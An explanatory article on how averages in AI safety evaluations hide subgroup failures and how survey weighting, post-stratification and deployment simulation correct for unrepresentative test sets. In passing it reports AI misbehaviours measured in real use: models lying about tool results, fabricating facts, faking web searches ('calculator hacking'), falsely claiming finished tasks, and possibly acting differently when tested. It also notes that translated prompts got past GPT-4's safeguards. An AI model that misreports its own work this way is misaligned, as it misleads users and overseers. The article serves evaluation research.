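# Finding subgroups where AI safety evaluations fail when the test sample is unrepresentative

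## What is a subgroup failure, and why can a test average hide it?

Developers and outside evaluators test a language model for safety by giving it a set of prompts, grading the responses and counting how often the model broke a rule. The main result is usually one percentage. A model can score well overall and still fail often for one kind of user, language or request. If the test set has few cases of that kind, those failures barely change the percentage. Finding such groups and estimating how often the model fails for them in actual use involves both search and survey sampling. Most of the tools come from opinion research and medicine, where statisticians dealt with skewed samples and uneven performance well before chat assistants existed.

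A *test case* is one prompt or scenario given to the model, together with the graded response. A *failure* is a response that the grader judged to break the safety criterion under test. Failures count as 1 and passes as 0, so the failure rate of any set of cases is the average of these values. A *subgroup* consists of all cases that satisfy a stated rule about their features, such as "not in English and long", and a *subgroup failure* is a high failure rate within a subgroup. The rule cannot use the grade. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a paper about classifiers that make decisions about people, explains that otherwise one could accuse any imperfect classifier of mistreating the group made up of exactly the cases it got wrong.

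The *target population* is the set of cases someone wants to draw a conclusion about, usually the requests the model will receive in use. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats it as a finite list, such as every customer-support conversation a system handled in a given period. The true rate for a group is then a fixed number, the average over all its members on the list, which a test estimates. An *unrepresentative sample* is a test set whose mix of cases differs from that of the target population.

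### An invented example

In an invented example, a company tests a chat assistant on 2,000 prompts. The company records the language and length of each prompt, which gives four *cells*, or combinations of feature values. It also knows from its traffic what share of real use falls in each cell.

| Cell | Test cases | Share of test | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
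| English, short | 1,400 | 70% | 14 | 1.0% | 50% |
| English, long | 400 | 20% | 10 | 2.5% | 20% |
| Other languages, short | 160 | 8% | 4 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Other languages, long | 40 | 2% | 6 | 15.0% | 8% |
| All | 2,000 | 100% | 34 | 1.7% | 100% |

The average failure rate is 1.7%, or 34 failures in 2,000 cases, but long prompts in other languages fail at 15%. The 15% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 40 cases. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion that is reasonably reliable for small counts, runs from about 7% to 29%. Even the low end is about four times the average.

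The average is the sum of each cell's failure rate multiplied by its share of the test. Long prompts in other languages make up 2% of the test, so they contribute only 0.3 percentage points. The average would have been 1.4% if the assistant had passed all 40 of these prompts and 3.4% if it had failed them all. A reader who sees only the average has little chance of telling an assistant that fails occasionally on all kinds of requests from one that is useless for one kind.

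Published evaluations also show averages hiding subgroup failures. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models in ten domains and found an average safety score of 73.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet none responded safely more than half the time in the privacy and impersonation domain. Those models are now old and their scores are out of date, but an average can still hide a weak domain in the same way. The problem has an older name from medical imaging, "hidden stratification". *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled, while the larger subsets dominated the overall measures.

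Safety researchers have studied language more than any other feature that can define a subgroup. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes consistent findings that safety weaknesses grow as a language becomes less represented. In a 2023 result it cites, translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for well-resourced languages. This pattern may not hold for a given model, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test of AI agents in several languages, English looked safer when the results for two models were pooled, but the breakdown by model showed this for only one of them. So pooling can also suggest a group difference that a particular model doesn't have.

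### Three quantities that people confuse

"How serious is the problem with long prompts in other languages?" could be a question about any of three numbers.

One figure is the failure rate in the subgroup, 15%. It matters to people who write such prompts and to anyone deciding whether the assistant is fit for those people to use.

Another is the failure rate in the whole target population. To estimate it, keep the failure rates of the four cells and swap the shares of the test for the shares of real use:

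0.50 × 1.0% + 0.20 × 2.5% + 0.22 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 15% = 2.75%.

This is 1.05 points, or more than half, above the test average of 1.7%. It also lies outside the 95% interval around that average, which runs from about 1.2% to 2.4%, because the interval accounts only for chance in drawing 2,000 cases from the test's mix, not for the mix being wrong. Long prompts in other languages, which are four times as common in use as in the test, account for 0.9 points of the gap. If all four cells had failed at the same rate, the wrong mix would not have changed the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found a similar pattern across 19 language-model benchmarks. Pruning over-represented topics changed the overall score substantially where performance was uneven across topics, and comparatively little where it was even.

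The remaining quantity is the subgroup's share of all failures. In the test, that share is 6 of 34, or 18%. In real use, it would be 1.2 of 2.75 percentage points, or 44%. It depends on both how common the subgroup is and how often the assistant fails on it, and it is the relevant number for reducing the total count of bad responses. A large share of failures can occur alongside a low failure rate. Short English prompts account for 14 of the 34 failures in the test, more than any other cell, but have the lowest failure rate. An engineer who started with the largest group of failures would therefore be working on the prompts where the assistant fails least often.

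### How a sample comes to be unrepresentative

In the example, the test's mix of recorded features differs from that of real use. Short English prompts make up 70% of the test but half of real use. Evaluators can correct this with survey weights, which are numbers attached to the test cases so that the weighted sample matches the target population. This works only if the tested cases in each cell resemble the real requests in that cell.

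Survey statisticians state this condition as *ignorable selection*. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, write R = 1 if a case enters the sample, x for its recorded features and y for its outcome. Selection is ignorable if

P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x).

Selection is called ignorable when, among cases with the same recorded features x, a failure is as likely to enter the test set as a pass. The term is misleading, and Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier complaint that the analyst certainly cannot ignore the selection. Ignorable selection still distorts the average until the analyst adjusts for x.

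Whether selection is ignorable also depends on which variables were recorded. Suppose the company had recorded each prompt's language but not its length. Weighting by language alone would give a population failure rate of 2.4%, below the actual 2.75%, because long prompts make up a fifth of non-English test cases but more than a quarter of non-English use. Long prompts are similarly underrepresented in the English test cases. Length affects both selection and failure, so selection is not ignorable when length is left out.

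A harder problem arises when selection depends on failure. Kawano and colleagues note that conversations reaching a human grader in a deployed system often do so through a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. If the company had collected its 40 long non-English cases this way, and a failed conversation was twice as likely to be included as a successful one, a true failure rate of about 8% would show up as 15%. Weighting by language and length would carry this inflated rate into the population estimate, because every case in the cell gets the same weight.

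Kawano and colleagues ran this experiment on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response for satisfaction. Because all the ratings are known, they could compare each estimate with the true value. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed them as if every response had been equally likely to be picked. Larger samples made the estimates look more certain without reducing their bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time.

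The graded cases alone can't show whether a case's inclusion in the sample depended on its outcome. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) models who takes part, with a coefficient γ for dependence on the outcome. When γ = 0, there is no such dependence and participation is called ignorable. The method must assume a mathematical form for both participation and the outcome. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that comparisons between subgroups may be invalid under selection bias unless the analyst states how the bias arose. Their evidence concerns prediction models for binary outcomes, such as health risks, but the logic doesn't depend on what kind of model produced the outcome. Test sets that attackers build by searching for failures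 are an extreme case of selection that depends on the outcome.

Finally, some kinds of case may be absent from the test set altogether. Weighting can't correct for this, because it only adjusts how much the existing cases count. Chen and colleagues require every member of the population to have some chance of selection, and they set aside the situation where some members have none. If we remove the 40 long non-English cases from the example and weight the other three cells by their relative shares of use, the estimate is again 1.7%. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because the failure rate is now unknown for 8% of real use. The population figure could be anything from 1.55% (if the assistant never failed on those cases) to 9.55% (if it always did). Only information from outside the test set can narrow that range.

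Gaps like this are normal in test sets that researchers write themselves. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) presents a benchmark of synthetic scenarios and states that they do not cover every Chinese region, age group or application, and do not estimate how common a problem is in the real world. Each combination of risk domain and dialogue mechanism has only one multi-turn item.

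### Prompts, users and graders

An evaluation contains up to three samples: the prompts, the users who wrote them, and the people or programs that graded the responses. Any one of these can be unrepresentative even if the others are representative.

The topic, language and format of a prompt all matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. The model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but in longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. A pooled score would depend on how many tests of each format the company ran.

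A test can have the right mix of prompts and still not represent the chatbot's users. For example, if bilingual staff translate the English prompts into Hindi, the test may have the right number of Hindi cases but none that resemble how Hindi speakers write to a chatbot.

It is easiest to forget that graders can be unrepresentative too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) treats the characteristics of raters separately from the content they rate, because each can differ between test and deployment. Its example is a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older and female, but whose raters are crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. Crowdworkers may also opt out of rating very sensitive content. Weighting can correct for this if the sensitivity of the content is recorded and explains who opts out, but not if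 people opt out because of the rating they would have given.

Machine graders make errors, and their error rates may differ across subgroups. In the joint test of agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, language models acting as judges tended to be more lenient than human graders. If a lenient judge missed a third of the failures among the 40 long non-English cases, the true count would be nine instead of the recorded six, a rate of 22.5%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in six languages and found that 6 of 25 responses (24%) to one set of Yoruba prompts were unsafe. The Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 43%, but it assumes the labels are correct, and a program assigned them without a Yoruba speaker having checked the six.

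### Why groups chosen in advance can miss the problem

Evaluators usually look for subgroup failures by picking a few features beforehand and reporting a failure rate for each value. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes this as standard practice in its field, where the features are recorded attributes such as a patient's age and sex. For the chat assistant, a report by language would give 1.3% for English and 5.0% for other languages. A report by length would give 1.2% for short prompts and 3.6% for long ones. Both reports suggest a problem, but neither shows the 15% failure rate for long prompts in languages other than English, because neither splits the prompts by both features at once.

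Reporting results for one feature at a time can miss a subgroup failure completely. Kearns and colleagues describe a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so a report on either feature alone shows perfect equality, even though every combination of race and gender is either entirely accepted or entirely rejected. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the general point that closing the gap on every attribute separately does not limit how large the gap between combinations can be.

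Reporting every combination is also impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Ten such features make 1,024 combinations, so a test of 2,000 cases would average about two cases for each. Evaluators therefore use procedures that search for the combinations worth reporting, such as decision trees, which split the cases by one feature at a time. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a group found in the data needs different statistical treatment from one fixed beforehand, since using the same cases to pick the group and to measure it can overstate the evidence. The risk is greatest for small groups, where a few failures that occur by chance can produce an alarming failure rate.

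## How far do safety test sets differ from real use?

Measuring the gap between a test set and real use requires data on both, and usually only the developer has data on real use. The main direct measurement so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

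### Replaying real conversations

Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the failures. The resulting rate is the forecast.
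5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the draw is random, each kind of request appears about as often in the test as in recent use. In the invented example, 2,000 prompts drawn this way would include about 160 long prompts in other languages instead of 40. Replayed conversations also look much less like tests to a model than handwritten prompts do, which matters if models behave differently when they detect a test.

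The simulation covers only one reply, and the user wrote the earlier messages in response to the older model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Their "real use" also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore don't cover these requests, and people may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats. The published rates are for kinds of failure, such as harassment, across all the sampled traffic, so they don't show whether the forecasts were equally good for every language or group of users.

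### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Some were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool's results. The team publicly registered its forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

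OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though 40 of those forecasts were retrospective.

Even with a correlation that high, forecasts for single categories can be far off. The forecast for lying about tools was very close, predicting that the rate would rise from 65 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 198 for GPT-5.4, where the actual rate was 207. For fabricated facts, though, the forecast was 127 and the actual rate was 322. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000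 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. A developer who relied on those nine forecasts would have been too optimistic about the behaviours they covered.

It is also hard to forecast a new model's behaviour better than by assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with a baseline that used the previous model's actual rates. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the behaviours that change a lot, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

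### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also give results on a test called Challenging Prompts. The test consists of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, so its mix of requests is very unusual. The results for GPT-5.4 show how far the two kinds of rate can differ. The last three columns give failures per 100,000 replies.

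| Kind of failure | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
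| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Hard prompts produce more failures, as expected, but they exaggerate the real failure rate by very different amounts across categories, so no single correction factor could convert test rates into real ones. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. Violence had the second-highest failure rate of the nine categories on the test but only the fifth-highest in real use. The test produced no failures for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, although both occurred in real use.

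To give the test a fair chance, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate relationship for each kind of failure. With x for the failure rate on the test and q for the rate in real use, they assumed

log q = α log x + β

and estimated α and β from three earlier models. That is only three data points for two unknowns. When the test rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, the formula gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

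The simulation scored better for six of the nine kinds of failure, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average difference, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Williams and colleagues report that earlier versions had p-values of 0.13 for the forecasts registered before release and 0.006 for the blinded April forecasts. They then found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts calculation, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They don't count the final result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

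The simulation had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Over three releases, the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the test had found no failures for any model and so couldn't indicate a change.

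### Getting the setting right as well as the prompts

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The mix of prompts then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the setting. Differences in the setting accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

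Tool use is harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

The team had another language model simulate the tools' responses and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. The simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model was then shown one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from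 guessing.

This shows that the simulated continuations fooled one judge, GPT-5.4, and the team had tuned the simulator against that judge. There is some separate evidence that the simulated failure rates are accurate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its failure rates roughly matched the real ones within the margins of error. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as the earlier model Sol. But the tasks OpenAI's employees set may differ a good deal from what customers ask a coding agent to do.

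### Can old public chats stand in for private ones?

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the same team, tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats.

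Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared the rates with those in real use. For 95% of the comparisons, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. Because the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to show whether a model meets a target. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 could appear as anything from about 1 to about 110.

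In a comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found a smaller average error with recent private ChatGPT conversations (a factor of 1.75) than with WildChat (a factor of 2.44). WildChat correctly showed which of two models had the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The match was much better for ordinary conversation than for work with tools. The 13 kinds of failure that WildChat predicted better were:

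- eleven kinds of disallowed or harmful content, including hate, harassment, self-harm and violence
- asking for needless confirmation
- claiming to have had experiences in the physical world.

The other six were falsely claiming to have finished a task, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and hiding uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll consider these the most closely tied to agents, and the errors for them were about 37 times larger. One exception was GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which occurred on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

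This pattern is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few involved anything like agentic work. The users had also agreed to publication, so they may have left out sensitive matters. Because they were talking to OpenAI's models, the dataset may fit those models better than others. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on WildChat prompts, but they had no real-use rates from the three developers other than OpenAI with which to check the results.

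Outside evaluators also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could read. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned actions rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Who can check OpenAI's figures

All the rates for real use in these studies come from OpenAI, whose employees sampled the conversations and whose model graded them. Outsiders can compare the registered forecasts with the published rates, redo the calculations and run models on WildChat themselves. But they can't recount the failures in private conversations, so they can't independently confirm the published rates.

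The forecast and the outcome depend on the same grader. If it misses half of the failures of some kind, both rates will be half their true value and the forecast will still look accurate. The close match is therefore evidence that the simulation reproduces what OpenAI's graders would find in real use. Whether the measured rates are close to the true ones depends on the quality of the graders.

The team disclosed that it had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when the correct figure was 267.7, even though the correction made the simulation look worse. The disclosure is a reason to trust the team's good faith, but an outside check would still be useful because someone without access to the private counts would have had trouble finding the error.

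### How much prompts change

Even a test set that matches today's use can go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with a framework called LENS. They divided the English-language part of WildChat by time, by region and by user group, grouping users by how early they had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. They then built 192 settings in which a model trained on one subset had to answer prompts from another.

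MAUVE was the main statistic of several used to measure the shift. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorts the prompts into clusters and compares how often two sets of prompts fall into each cluster. The score is near 1 when the sets are very similar and near 0 when they barely overlap.

To measure the effect on performance, they trained two copies of a small open model for each setting, one on the original prompts and the other, the "oracle", on prompts of the same kind as those in the evaluation. Both copies answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Some comparisons were ties.

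| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | Settings | Average MAUVE score | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

For comparison, randomly chosen sets of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. Averaged over all settings, the model trained on other prompts lost 73% of its comparisons. The paper's abstract calls this a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in performance. The figure doesn't measure the margin of each loss, which may be small.

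The size of the shift also doesn't explain the losses very well. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, but the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. The study's design may be part of the reason. For a later period, the oracle trained on data from all months up to that point, including the months the other model had learned from, while for user groups and regions the two models learned from separate sources. The oracle may also have seen near-copies of the evaluation prompts, since Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly.

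LENS measures how well small, narrowly trained models follow instructions, so it doesn't show how much a large assistant's safety would suffer. Its more useful finding here is that people in different places sent very different prompts to the same service, even when writing in English. A test set from one region could therefore represent use in another poorly.

Safety failure rates also vary over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in user prompts may not fully explain the variation. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

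### Why a representative sample misses rare failures

A sample can match real use perfectly and still be a poor way to look for rare, severe failures. If failures occur independently at a rate p, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails on 1 in 100,000 requests, a sample of 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of containing a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 requests. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

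An audit may also overlook a failure that appears only once, and a rate estimated from a single case is very uncertain. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment, they assumed their audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still recommends adversarial testing for rare risks.

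The alternative is to oversample, which means testing more of the cases where failures seem likely. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 requests overall, but only in requests about one dangerous topic that makes up 0.1% of use. The failure rate within that topic is then 1%. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten on the topic and most likely no failures, while a random sample of 1,000 requests on the topic would contain about ten failures. Multiplying the 1% rate by the topic's 0.1% share of use gives the overall rate of 1 in 100,000.

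That last step works only because the evaluator knows how much more likely a request on the topic was to enter the sample. Evaluators should record these selection probabilities when they draw the test so that they can reweight the results. For Challenging Prompts, the probabilities were unknown, and the researchers had to guess from three earlier models how the test related to real use.

Oversampling a dangerous topic can also make the estimate of failures across all use too low, because the sample won't include cases where the same failure occurs in requests that nobody thought suspicious. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving every request some chance of selection and suspicious requests a higher chance.

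The same applies when a program selects the suspicious cases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method that collects five replies to every prompt, then uses the results and the prompts' features to predict which prompts would show failures if tested many more times. This can save a lot of computing time. But if evaluators give extra tests only to the prompts with the highest predicted risk, they learn little about failures among the prompts rated lower-risk. They could estimate how many failures the predictor missed by testing a random sample of those other prompts just as many times.

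## How do survey weights and post-stratification correct a failure rate?

An evaluator who knows how the mix of cases in a test set differs from the mix in real use can correct the failure rate by counting some test cases more heavily than others. Each case gets a survey weight equal to its cell's share of real use divided by that cell's share of the test. In the invented example, short English prompts make up 50% of use and 70% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

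| Cell | Test cases | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1,400 | 0.71 | 14 | 10 |
| English, long | 400 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Other languages, short | 160 | 2.75 | 4 | 11 |
| Other languages, long | 40 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 2,000 | | 34 | 55 |

The weighted failure rate is 55 / 2,000 = 2.75%, the same as the population rate calculated earlier. Long prompts in other languages account for 24 of the 55 weighted failures, again 44%.

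Evaluators can calculate such weights in several ways, and the choice depends on what they know about how cases entered the test and about the target population.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

If evaluators drew the test cases at random from a list of real requests, they know the probability πᵢ that request i entered the test. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, weights each case by the inverse of this probability. With yᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated number of failures in the population is

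T = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the test cases. Suppose the assistant handled a million requests in a month, of which 80,000 were long and not in English. If the company tested 40 of these, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, so the six failures stand for 12,000. Adding the other three cells gives 27,500 failures in a million requests, or 2.75% again.

This estimator is unbiased if every member of the population had some chance of selection and sampling is the only source of error (Dagdoug, Goga and Haziza, 2021, *Model-assisted estimation in high-dimensional settings for survey data*). Grading errors would still distort the estimate.

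Turning the total into a rate requires the size of the population. The normalised form of the estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter here, so 0.71 and 4 work as well as 357 and 2,000. The normalised form has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but it is often more stable. If each request enters the test independently and the sample happens to contain 1,900 cases instead of 2,000, the Horvitz-Thompson total will tend to be about 5% too low, but the normalised rate won't because its denominator shrinks too.

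Researchers already use both forms to evaluate language models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) includes a method that tests a model on a small part of a benchmark and uses the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to estimate its score on the full benchmark. The target population is the benchmark, so the estimate is only as representative of real use as the full benchmark. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses normalised weights to estimate scores for the mix of cases in deployment.

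Selection probabilities are unknown for most safety tests, because someone wrote or collected the prompts without drawing them from a list. The evaluator can still estimate the weights by pooling the test cases with a random sample of real requests and training a model to predict which source each case came from. If e(x) is the predicted probability that a case with features x came from the test, its weight is (1 − e(x)) / e(x) when the two samples are the same size. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) call this propensity score reweighting in *Universal adaptability* and note that logistic regression is the usual model. In the example, 2,000 test cases would include about 40 long prompts in other languages, and 2,000 real requests would include about 160, so e(x) is 0.2 and the weight is 4, as before.

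With many features, the corrected failure rate depends on the form of the model used to estimate the weights. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes*, a paper on applying clinical trial results to wider populations, states that such weights require a correctly specified selection model. They can also become very unstable where the chance of inclusion is close to zero.

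### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification estimates the failure rate in each cell and averages the rates by the cells' known population shares:

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ,

where Wₕ is the share of real use in cell h and pₕ is the failure rate among the test cases there. This is the calculation that first gave 2.75%, and it always agrees with weighting when the weights are the ratios of the two shares. The evaluator must know the population share of every cell and have at least one test case in each. Selection probabilities aren't needed if selection is ignorable.

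*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) also used post-stratification, but to correct for missing prompts. The researchers rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles, and some prompts produced no usable rewrite. If hard prompts dropped out more often, the remaining test would be too easy. The researchers grouped the original prompts by difficulty, measured as the average performance of all the models, and weighted the groups back to their original shares. The target was again the original benchmark, so the correction doesn't measure how hard real requests are.

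Sometimes the company knows the totals for each feature but not for their combinations. It might know from one report that 30% of requests are not in English and from another that 28% are long. *Raking* adjusts the weights to one total at a time:

1. Weight the cases by language, giving English cases 0.78 and others 3. Long prompts now make up only 21.6% of the weighted sample.
2. Multiply the weights of long prompts by 1.30 and those of short prompts by 0.92. Length now matches, but the share of other languages has slipped to 29.8%.
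3. Repeat both adjustments until language and length match together.

In the example, raking gives a 7.8% share for long prompts in other languages and a failure rate of 2.73%, almost the same as with the full table. The results are close because raking preserves the test's association between language and length, as measured by the odds ratio, which happens to be similar in real use.

The raked estimate would be wrong if language and prompt length were associated differently in real use than in the sample. Suppose long non-English prompts made up 15% of use, with 30% of requests still not in English and 28% still long. The true failure rate would be 3.5%, but raking would still give 2.73% because it matches only those two totals.

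Raking is one form of *calibration*, which changes the starting weights as little as possible while making the weighted sample match known totals. Dagdoug and colleagues note that matching many totals can produce widely varying weights and unstable estimates.

### What weighting costs

Weighting removes one error at the price of a larger chance error. *Kish's formula* gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision:

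n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the 2,000 test cases, the effective sample size n_eff is 2,000² / 2,964, or about 1,350, so the uneven weights reduce it by roughly a third. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p) / n_eff), or 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.29 points for the unweighted average.

Even 0.45 is too low here. Kish's formula treats outcomes as equally variable at every weight, but in the example the cell with the largest weight is also the most variable. Survey statisticians can instead add up the uncertainty cell by cell. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the standard formula for a weighted average of separately sampled groups, and for failure rates it becomes

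Var(p) = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ,

where nₕ is the number of test cases in the cell. The square root is 0.57 points. The 40 long prompts in other languages contribute 64% of the variance, although they are 2% of the test. On this calculation the corrected rate is about as precise as one from 840 randomly drawn requests.

The corrected rate is 1.05 points above the test average of 1.7%, with a standard error of 0.38 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval around the corrected rate, about 1.6% to 3.9%, includes the test average, but this doesn't mean the correction is unnecessary, because both figures come from the same 2,000 cases and share much of their chance error.

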